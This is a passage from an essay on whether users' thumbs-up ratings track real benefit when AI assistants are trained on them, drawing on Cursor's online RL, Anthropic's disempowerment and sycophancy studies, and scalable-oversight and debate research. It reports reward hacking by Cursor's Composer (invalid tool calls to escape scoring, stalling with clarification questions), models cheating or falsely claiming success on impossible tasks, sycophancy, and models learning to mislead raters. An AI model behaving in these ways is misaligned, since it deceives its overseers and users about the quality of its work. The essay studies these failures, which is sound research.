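4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
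5. It is easy to rank solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Some preparation can make a task easier to check. A maths problem is trivial to mark once somebody has written an answer key, and good tests do the same for code. Wei's best example of what this makes possible is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. Its problems have included finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Flattery doesn't help there, because a program can check whether the hexagons fit.

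The law is a rule of thumb, and part of Wei's evidence for it has a selection problem. He notes that AI has solved most benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would have had trouble becoming popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed.

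The law also supports part of the warning that people use it to dismiss. A thumbs-up takes seconds, millions of users can give one at the same time, and averaging them makes answers easy to rank. It therefore meets all five conditions as a measure of approval, though it may fail the first and fourth as a measure of benefit. Wei says that in the history of deep learning people have been able to optimise virtually anything they could measure. If so, developers who train on approval should expect to get a great deal of it, whether or not users benefit. And if AI improves fastest where checking is easy, personal advice will be among the last areas in which developers can stop relying on opinions. The law does not establish how much of an assistant's work is easy to check.

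Silver and Sutton want to extend training on results well beyond maths and code. They distinguish "human prejudgement", where a person scores an action before seeing its results, from "grounded" rewards, which come from the action's effects in the world. They argue that prejudgement limits how good a system can become, because the system cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs, generated around 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They suggest that a health assistant could similarly learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results.

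People can supply grounded rewards too. In Silver and Sutton's examples, a user reports how a cake tasted or how bad a headache is after following the assistant's suggestion. Unlike the JTPA survey question, these reports don't require people to work out how they would have fared otherwise.

The training method can then supply some of the missing comparison, because the model varies its answers at random. Some headaches go away by themselves, but on average this happens equally often after either suggestion, so across many similar users the difference in reported pain reflects the suggestions. In effect, the developer is constantly running a small randomized experiment that measures a real outcome instead of approval. This answers the objection that a good outcome doesn't prove good advice, at least when somebody records the outcome soon enough to use it.

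Many important outcomes take a long time to appear. Silver and Sutton themselves note that AI can't learn from the physical world faster than events happen in it, and they count this as a safety advantage because it may slow AI's improvement of itself. For this comparison, the delay is a drawback, because a developer in a hurry will have far more data on user approval than on long-term outcomes. Users can give a thumbs-up within seconds, while the effect of a diet takes years to measure.

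A grounded signal also may not measure benefit. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes health metrics and exam results, but also profit, sales, visits and likes. These are all real events in the world, and an assistant could increase any of them at its users' expense.

Silver and Sutton's own design also relies on user approval. A user would state a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network would turn it into a mixture of measurable signals. The user's satisfaction would then adjust that mixture, so the measurable signals would serve the top-level goal of user feedback. Silver and Sutton see this as a safeguard because people could correct a badly chosen target before it did much damage, though they say that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. The safeguard depends on users noticing that the target is bad, and a user who feels fitter on a useless program would tell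 the system to continue.

### Users with work to finish

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its models on how programmers respond to them at work. This is the most practical evidence for the view, because these users have a strong reason to reject bad answers. A programmer loses time when an edit breaks a program, however pleasantly the assistant presented the edit.

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

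0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28 percent higher. If that 28 percent is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to dismiss. Training on user reactions had taught the model to keep quiet more often, which is hardly what one would expect from a system that had learned to ingratiate itself.

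Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, and that the user is the hardest part to simulate. Cursor therefore gives a version of the model to real users, collects billions of tokens of their interactions, and converts their reactions into rewards that it uses to update the model. It then tests the new version to make sure it hasn't got worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions in a day.

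In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. The improvements are small, but a company that updates a model several times a day could accumulate many of them. Cursor reported these figures itself and gave no margins of error. Faster responses may also explain some of the fall in complaints.

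The same account describes two ways in which Composer learned to cheat. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say how anyone noticed the problem.

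In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, but it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, and nothing in the reward made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses that contained edits fell sharply. The behaviour was harder to recognise as cheating because asking is often the right thing to do, but Cursor's staff caught it through monitoring and changed the reward.

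Jackson and colleagues are optimistic about these cases. They say that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users who are trying to get something done are less forgiving, so "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report". The two examples support this only in part. Cursor did find and fix both problems, probably faster than it could have with a new model every few months. But in the account, neither discovery is attributed to user complaints, and a hack can serve as a bug report only if someone is measuring something it makes worse. In the first case, the company had been discarding the examples that would have shown the failure. In the second, staff noticed because they were tracking how often the model edited code, a number outside the faulty part of the reward.

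The lesson also assumes, as Jackson and colleagues openly state, that the reward "truly captures what users want". If it does, a higher reward means a better model. A kept edit is a better proxy for what users want than a thumbs-up, since it records what programmers did with the code and not just what they thought of it. But it is still a proxy, because programmers keep code they haven't read closely as well as code that works, and some of it may have a security hole that nobody has found yet. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a fault that takes a month to appear comes too late to count against the edit that caused it. Cursor expects its agents to take on longer jobs, so that users will judge finished work instead of single changes. Each judgement should then be more informative, although there will be fewer of them.

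## The view that the gap is confined to certain uses

Programmers who use Cursor usually notice when an edit breaks their code, while most trainees in the job programs could not tell whether a course had raised their pay. Anyone who accepts both findings can take the middle position that approval is a good guide to benefit on most tasks and a bad one on some, and that developers can tell in advance which are which. If so, they could keep training models on users' thumbs-ups for spreadsheet formulas, and rely on something else where approval misleads.

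Some people who hold this view expect trouble in conversations about relationships, health, beliefs and other personal matters. Others think the problem depends on difficulty, and expect approval to fail on any subject once the person giving it can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

### A week of conversations with Claude

The best evidence for drawing the line by subject comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. The study calls people "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about the world are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows this directly, because it doesn't reveal what the user truly values or did next. The researchers therefore measured "disempowerment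 potential", or whether a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects.

The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion potential. Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant supports false or unfounded beliefs, for instance by agreeing that a neighbour is spying on the user through the television. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users let the assistant decide what is right or whether they are good people. Action distortion potential arises when users let the assistant make decisions that depend on their values, such as what to write to an estranged partner.

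Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each of the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 other conversations on these three scales and four related ones. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74 percent of the time and was within one level 96 percent of the time.

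Among the severe kinds, reality distortion potential was the most common, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of 1 in 2,100 for severe value judgement distortion potential and 1 in 6,000 for severe action distortion potential. These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

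The rates varied a lot by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 percent each for health and for society and culture, and under 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. On these numbers, the problem is concentrated in a small and recognisable part of Claude's use.

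The low figure for software is partly a result of how reality distortion was defined, though. The classifier was instructed not to count incorrect code or wrong calculations, so the figure leaves out programmers who happily accept code with a security hole. It shows that few people ask Claude to confirm things like conspiracy theories while working on software, but it can't show that programmers are good judges of code.

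The severe rates are also low enough for classification errors to matter. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a forum post announcing the study, suspected that false positives alone could account for them. Wrongly marking one harmless conversation in a thousand as severe would produce more cases than the study found. The initial screening should have removed many potential false positives, but a check on 50 conversations can't detect errors that rare. The differences between topics are more reliable, because random errors would not produce a rate several times higher in relationship chats than elsewhere.

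The study's descriptions of these conversations need similar care. Claude wrote them by summarising groups of similar chats, and they include assistants replying "CONFIRMED" to users who believed they were being followed. In *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warns that such summaries sometimes reflect worst-case assumptions and should not be used to estimate how common a harm is. It recommends classifiers with fixed categories for that purpose, and Sharma and colleagues used such classifiers to get their main rates.

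### What users thought of these conversations

Claude's users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on 563,612 of these rated conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8 percent of them. The rate was higher among conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds.

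The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. Ratings fell well below the baseline where users appeared to have acted, or judged something, against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted, then written that they instantly regretted it. But ratings stayed above the baseline where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. The Cambridge-Somerville study suggests something similar. People can complain about a harm they have noticed, but someone who holds a false belief doesn't experience it as false.

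The difference in ratings also comes partly from how the categories were defined. The main sign of a regretted action was the user expressing regret, so a low rating was almost guaranteed. The signs of an adopted belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that are likely to press thumbs-up. The sizes of the differences therefore mean little, but the contrast does establish that approval reflects harms people recognise and misses at least some that they don't.

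Timing may also explain part of the higher approval. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent a year later, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. Sharma and colleagues compared these conversations with a single baseline for the whole period, so the conversations would look more popular than average even if users in any given month rated them no differently from others. This could account for up to about four percentage points of the difference.

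More basically, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Someone who has spent an hour talking to Claude about their marriage may press thumbs-up out of gratitude, whatever it said. Training depends on whether people prefer the disempowering answer to the available alternative, which a rating of one whole conversation can't show. The ratings also come only from Claude users who chose to press a button. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and that they mostly measured potential for harm rather than harm itself.

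One of their findings is evidence against drawing the line by subject. They considered adjusting the approval results for subject, but found consistent patterns across subjects and reported only the total. Subject seems to affect how often these conversations happen more than how users react to them. A developer who discarded the thumbs-up data from relationship chats would remove many of the cases where approval misleads. But a conversation that began with a tax question and ended with Claude agreeing that there was a plot by the tax office would stay in the data, probably with a thumbs-up.

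### Whether a reward model passes the preference on

Users' ratings can change an assistant only if developers use them to train it, usually through a reward model. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a standard Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used Claude to generate 3,600 conversations in which a bad assistant might go wrong, and kept the 360 that most reliably led a model to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the reward model selected the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets of these replies.

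Selecting from a larger set of replies applies stronger optimization pressure. The share of disempowering replies among those selected should have risen with the size of the set if the reward model scored them higher, and fallen if it scored them lower. That share hardly changed. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it also means that this reward model would do little to correct the behaviour.

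The published examples cast doubt on whether the behaviour always needs correcting. In one, a parent asks whether to give in to a three-year-old having a tantrum because the television is off. Both replies advise holding firm and suggest what to say to the child. The reply labelled disempowering gives instructions, while the other adds that the parent knows the child best and asks how things are going. The reward model scored the first at 1.25 and the second at 0.56. Many parents dealing with a tantrum would also prefer the first, and they might well be right. Sharma and colleagues concede that their grader was noisy and sometimes distinguished between replies with identical advice by whether they included a phrase like the one about knowing the child best, so "disempowering" in this test is a loose stand-in for "less beneficial".

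A line drawn by subject is at least easy to act on, as Anthropic has shown. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship conversations for training its next models, and had another copy of Claude grade the replies against the company's written principles. In tests based on real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it improved on other personal subjects too. Much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new data caused the improvement.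 But the method fits the middle view, since it finds a subject where approval misleads and grades answers there by a different standard.

### When the evaluator can't judge the answer

The argument for drawing the line by difficulty is older than ChatGPT. It comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who used it to mean making good use of limited human supervision. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The emphasis had moved from the scarcity and expense of evaluators to their inability to recognize the right answer, however long they looked.

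The argument is that training on evaluators' approval mostly rewards good answers as long as evaluators can tell good answers from bad ones. As tasks get harder, evaluators eventually cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake, and training then rewards answers for being convincing.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the fullest recent version of this view. It is about plans to have AI agents do the research on making later AI systems safe. Following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, it places tasks on a scale from "crisp" to "fuzzy". Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, and experts agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but people can still judge many of them well. For example, it is hard to specify what makes a photograph a picture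 of a bus, but anyone can see whether it is one. Bowkis and colleagues put most writing among the fuzzy tasks that people judge well, and they think this is why models have learned to write well from human feedback. The problem they see is with fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's behaviour in new situations.

They argue that optimization changes which mistakes remain on these tasks. Suppose a model makes ten obvious and ten subtle errors in every thousand answers, and reviewers catch nine of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones. Training penalises only the errors reviewers catch, so it will remove nearly all the obvious errors but few of the subtle ones. Reviewers will find fewer problems and approve more answers, even though about half the original errors remain. Experiments in which training on approval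 made models better at misleading their raters suggest this can happen in practice.

People have always had to judge work they don't fully understand, and science has progressed anyway. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this progress to repeated testing. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", but later experiments and a better theory eventually led them to abandon the idea. Most fields can tolerate errors until testing reveals them. Bowkis and colleagues think AI safety can't, because a mistaken judgement that a model is safe could lead to a catastrophe before anyone corrects it. For a user asking about a pension or a diagnosis, the consequences are smaller, but by the time an error shows up it may be too late to help that user.

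### Attempts to help the evaluator

Much of the work on scalable oversight proposes ways to help people judge answers they could not judge alone. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two proposals from 2018, Paul Christiano and colleagues' iterated amplification and Leike and colleagues' recursive reward modelling. Both break a hard evaluation into easier ones that people can handle and then combine the results. For example, someone who can't assess a long medical report might have one assistant check the statistics and another check the sources, and then judge their findings. In debate, a third proposal from that year by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. The hope is that the judge will notice a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out.

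Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate, but their experiment also bears on ordinary approval. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten obscure scientific and technological developments and chose non-experts as judges. Each judge first said which statement they believed. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Others questioned a single copy that argued for either the true or the false statement, a set-up meant to resemble the training signal in RLHF.

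After a debate, the share of judges with the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which left about two in five wrong. After talking to a single persuader, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, no better than tossing a coin. These judges were assessing a fluent answer on a subject they didn't know, as many users of assistants do, and their verdicts were no guide to whether it was true. The comparison somewhat favors debate, because its judges started ten points lower. The percentages also suggest groups of only about 90 and 80 people, which could easily finish nine points apart by chance.

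Debate was less dependable when weaker AI models did the judging. When the models weren't told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though chance could explain the fall. This matters because developers who want millions of judgements will be tempted to get them from models.

Earlier results were also mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but otherwise it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. More recently, researchers have begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues credit this work with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, the result in the title of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model supplying the judgements.)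 In another experiment, debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

None of these methods has yet removed the limit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Every method worked less often as the supervised system became stronger relative to its supervisor. Bowkis and colleagues add that breaking up a hard judgement often leaves pieces that also require judgement, and that nobody has a good way to recombine pieces whose errors are related. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* reported no known documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

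### Where the two lines disagree

The two versions of the middle view give the same result for many tasks, and evidence from the social programs can't fully separate them. Cabot's counselling dealt with a boy's personal life and its effects were hard to judge, so both versions would count it among the cases where approval fails. The job programs fit the version based on difficulty better, because trainees misjudged them even though pay is not an especially emotional subject.

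For AI, the predictions separate on hard technical tasks and easy personal ones.

| Task | If subject decides | If difficulty decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a spreadsheet formula | Approval is a good guide | Approval is a good guide |
| Checking a large program for security holes | Approval is a good guide | Approval is a poor guide for most users |
| Wording a birthday message to a sister | Approval is suspect | Approval is a good guide |
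| Deciding whether to leave a partner | Approval is a poor guide | Approval is a poor guide |

On the security check, difficulty looks like a better criterion than subject, which would treat the work as safe because it is software. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time. The testers knew the tasks were impossible, but a user who didn't would see a report that the job was done and might well approve of it.

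Difficulty also explains some of the trouble with personal subjects, since Claude hears only one side of a quarrel and neither it nor the user can know what the other person is thinking. But it doesn't explain all of it. Somebody who asks an assistant to confirm that they are a prophet doesn't lack technical knowledge, and probably wouldn't welcome a second assistant arguing the other side. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user had asked it to. In such cases people may be able to tell a good answer from a bad one and still prefer the bad one, and better tools for evaluators would do little to change that preference.

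The way users challenge answers points to the same distinction. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that users frequently checked or disputed what an assistant told them in 14.0 percent of technical help conversations and 12.4 percent of information-seeking conversations, but in only 5.2 percent of writing conversations. This suggests that people scrutinise answers most when they have something to check them against. But in Anthropic's study of personal guidance, users pushed back most often about relationships, in 21 percent of conversations compared with an average of 15 percent elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of the conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without it. Programmers who object are usually reporting that something is broken, while some of the users who objected about relationships seem to have shown the assistant only which answer they wanted.

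Approval probably fails for two separate reasons, either because people can't judge the answer or because they don't want the accurate one. A developer could test for the first by asking experts and novices to rate the same answers. If people can't judge the answer, a lawyer's ratings of advice about a lease should match its quality much more closely than a tenant's do. If people don't want the accurate answer, the lawyer's advantage should shrink when the advice is about the lawyer's own lease.

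The two reasons also lead to different forecasts. A boundary set by subject stays roughly where it is unless people start using assistants for different things, but one set by difficulty moves as the models improve and people give them harder work. For example, a programmer who once read every line of a ten-line edit may now approve a day of an agent's work based on the agent's own summary.

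## Do users' ratings follow measured results?

If approval is a good guide to benefit on some task, the people who rate an AI's help most highly should usually be the ones who got the best results from it. Checking this requires both ratings and results from the same use of AI, with the results measured by something other than people's opinion of the help. Several recent studies measured both, and many report the relation as a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking people by their ratings gives the same order as ranking them by their results, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

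If the warning carries over to AI, the correlations between users' ratings and measured results should be near zero or negative, like those in the job-training programs. If the warning is misleading, they should be clearly positive wherever users can test an answer. If the middle view is right, they should be high for some tasks and low for others, and the pattern should help show whether subject or difficulty explains the difference.

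### Judging a conversation without seeing the result

Customer service makes a good test because it is possible to check whether an agent changed the right booking. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used a benchmark in which AI agents deal with customers of a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and a largely automatic check of the company's records determines whether the agent did what the customer needed. Without knowing whether the agent had succeeded, three paid annotators rated each of 150 transcripts for satisfaction, helpfulness, clarity and two other qualities.

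The rank correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.147, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the other four ratings did no better. Bodhwani and colleagues emphasise that 57.5 percent of the conversations that satisfied the annotators (at least 5 out of 7) had failed, which is 23 of 40. The failure rate was almost the same among the other conversations, at 63 of 110, or 57.3 percent. A high rating therefore did not help predict whether the customer got what they came for. In the starkest case, the conversation broke off in the middle of the task, and the annotators still gave it 4.6 out of 7.

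With only 40 satisfying conversations, their true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 73 percent, so satisfaction could still be modestly related to failure in either direction. A more serious limit is that the study included no real customers. A real customer would find out within days that the refund had not arrived, but the annotators only read conversations in which a language model played the customer.

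Outside readers may also rate conversations differently from the users who took part in them. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers people who cooked or did DIY with a conversational assistant. Three annotators rated transcripts from the user's point of view, and their ratings agreed well with one another (a rank correlation of 0.70) but only weakly with the users' own (0.24). The customer-service result is therefore better evidence about paid raters, who also judge conversations they took no part in, than about users who press a thumbs-up button.

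Bodhwani and colleagues also used language models as judges on a larger set of conversations, 40.2 percent of which had failed. One judge was given only the dialogue and scored how the conversation would have felt to the shopper. Of the conversations it rated satisfying, 32.7 percent had failed. Another judge was also given the shopper's goal and the agent's actions, and its instructions listed resolving the task among the first things to consider. Of the conversations it accepted, only 20.0 percent had failed. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's access to evidence matters more than its ability. That may be right, but the two judges were also asked different questions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of seeing the result from the effect of being asked about it.

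The satisfaction scores also depended on the simulated customer's personality. Agents succeeded equally often with anxious and sceptical customers (38 percent of the time), but the judge that scored how the conversation felt gave the two groups scores 1.2 points apart on the seven-point scale.

### Learning from a tutor

Real users rated their own conversations in Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWSIM*, a study that included AI tutoring in competition mathematics. Participants took a short test, worked through a problem with the tutor, took a second test and then rated the quality of the conversation out of ten. Each did this three times, with a different tutor each time. The researchers measured learning as

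knowledge gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

so a gain of 0.5 means that a participant picked up half of the marks they had been missing. Across 123 participants, the rank correlation between quality ratings and knowledge gain was −0.27. People who thought more highly of their tutors tended to have learned less.

Part of this negative correlation comes from mixing people of different ability. Advanced participants gave higher ratings than novices and gained less on average, because they had less left to learn. Lee and colleagues respond that the correlation was also negative among novices (−0.21) and among intermediate participants (−0.36). But only the intermediate result is statistically significant, and it is based on 35 people. The average gains were also tiny, ranging from −0.15 to 0.17 across the groups, so the measure of learning must contain a lot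 of noise. High ratings evidently weren't a sign of learning, but it is much less clear that they were a sign of *not* learning. Student ratings of university teachers were a similarly poor guide to learning.

The correlation is also an imperfect guide to training on approval because it compares people with one another, while training mostly compares answers to the same request. Suppose Ana already knows most of the material. She rates her two tutors 8 and 9, and learns a little from each. Ben knows almost nothing, rates the same tutors 4 and 5, and learns a lot from each. If both students gave the extra point to the tutor who taught them more, their ratings would be an excellent training signal, even though Ana was happier and learned less. Ratings can therefore be useful for training even when the correlation across people is zero or negative. Most of the studies that compare ratings with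 results have this weakness, because they measure whether satisfied people did well, not whether a given person preferred the more useful answer.

More specific questions may help a little. Lee and colleagues also asked whether the tutor had given too much information at once, and advanced participants who said yes tended to learn less (−0.30). Among novices the relation was reversed but not significant, so the reversal could easily be chance.

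### Effort and expectations

The job trainees gave more credit to courses that involved more help, regardless of how those courses affected their wages. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) found something similar, and more evidence that satisfaction and quality can be unrelated. They analysed 184 sessions in which people used an AI agent to plan a trip, analyse a table of data or write a survey of earlier research. A language model graded the finished work against a rubric, and its grades agreed fairly well with human ones (0.68). The rank correlation between users' satisfaction and the quality of the work was 0.03. When the question was about the quality of the outcome, the correlation rose to 0.14, which is still weak.

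In another 42 sessions, people used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a dataset and draw a chart. Their ratings of the AI's speed, its effectiveness and their own confidence in the result were almost uncorrelated with the quality of the work (all correlations were within 0.05 of zero). But among sessions of similar quality, people were more confident the more text they had written and read (a correlation of 0.41). They seem to have taken their effort as evidence that the chart was good.

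In the larger set of sessions, satisfaction fell as the amount of text grew (−0.24, again at similar quality), so more effort does not always make users happier. Those users were probably responding to a real drawback, because an hour spent correcting an agent is a burden even if the final plan is excellent. A grade for the finished plan leaves out that burden and may also leave out what the user wanted. A grader can see whether an itinerary covers the right days, but not that the traveller hates museums. On a task like this, the user's opinion may be the better measure of benefit, and some of the missing correlation may be due to flaws in the rubric.

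What people hear about a model beforehand also affects their opinion of it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Participants first saw a page that described the model accurately, as a better one or as a worse one. They then used the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 graded the results.

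Better models led to better work, and the description made no detectable difference to quality. But how far people's views of the model had changed by the end was more strongly related to whether it had met their expectations than to the quality of the work. The researchers expressed these relations in standard deviations, where 0 means no relation and larger numbers mean stronger ones. The quality of the work had an effect of −0.01 on the change in how useful and easy to use people thought the model was, and 0.11 on the change in how intelligent they thought it was. Neither differed significantly from zero. The effects of meeting expectations on the same two changes were 0.47 and 0.50.

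This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Someone who expected an excellent model and got one had no reason to change their mind, so a study of *changes* in opinion could miss a real link between opinion and quality. The quality scores were also unreliable. GPT-5's grades correlated only 0.30 with those of human graders, who agreed with one another no better than that. On the usual statistical assumptions, this much noise would make any true relation look a little over half its real size. But Imai and colleagues used considerably more reliable grades and also found that satisfaction was unrelated to quality.

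Expectations seem to matter less when people can watch themselves succeed or fail. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants did a simple pointing task, in some rounds with the false belief that an AI was helping them. They expected to do better in those rounds, but their ratings afterwards were no different. People know at once when they miss a target, whereas a joke acronym gives no such clear sign of failure. Although there was no AI support, most participants said they had noticed it and generally spoke well of it.

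Programmers made a related mistake in a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. As Imai and colleagues summarise it, experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI, but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The trial used AI tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is no guide to how current models affect programmers. The developers' misjudgment is still relevant. They could see whether the code worked, but not how long the same job would have taken them without AI.

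### When accuracy means disagreeing

In all these cases, people might have given better ratings if they had known more. In other cases, they may not want the accurate answer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) examined this by comparing four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. One had to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Two had to be agreeable, one of them even at the expense of the facts, and the fourth had no special instructions. The first test used quiz questions and a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer. The accurate version ended up with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6 percent and the most agreeable one 8.7 percent.

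Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accurate version about 0.8 points lower than the uninstructed one for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust. Another 198 people used the versions to get feedback on two emails they had written. The emails improved slightly with every version, and the final drafts, as graded by a language model, did not differ significantly in quality between versions. In the policy discussions, people changed their minds 36 to 39 percent of the time, whichever version they talked to.

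Approval therefore fell noticeably while the measured outcomes stayed about the same. This gap doesn't show that people preferred something that harmed them. Naveed and Fain note that they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. The participants never saw the quiz questions, and the question of banning plastics has no answer key, so they had no chance to see that the accurate version was right. The people who rated the policy discussions were also not the people whose emails were graded. Finally, the instructions changed the model's warmth along with its willingness to disagree, so a version that disagreed more kindly might have lost much less approval.

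It is mildly reassuring that the two agreeable versions earned no higher ratings than the uninstructed one, which already agreed with 72 to 80 percent of the opinions users stated in the tests. Users did notice when the flattery was removed.

Discussions with the accurate version had one distinctive effect, which was to lower people's confidence in their opinion more often (13.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent for the uninstructed version). This difference was no longer clearly significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Losing confidence is a benefit only if the person had been too confident, which can't be determined for a policy question.

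Advice about personal conflicts is a clearer case of approval rising as outcomes worsen. Myra Cheng and colleagues published the main study in *Science* in March 2026. They found that chatbots tended to side with users even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). Naveed and Fain's summary of the results says that sycophantic advice made people more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that users could still prefer and trust this advice. The thumbs-up that Claude's users gave to conversations in which they seemed to adopt false beliefs fits the same pattern.

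The outcome measured here is whether people said they were willing to make up, not whether any friendship or marriage recovered. Being willing to make up isn't always good, since some people who complain about a partner or a friend are right. But if users were wrong in a fair share of these conflicts, the advice they preferred left them worse off than the advice they liked less.

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin (2026) objects that experiments of this kind compare a more sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one. To find out whether chatbots harm people, researchers would have to compare them with whatever people would otherwise have used. Someone angry with their sister might have called a friend, who might also have taken their side. The objection is sound if the question is whether people would be better off without chatbots, but it has less force for training, which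 only has to rank one answer against another.

### Pleasant conversations and later well-being

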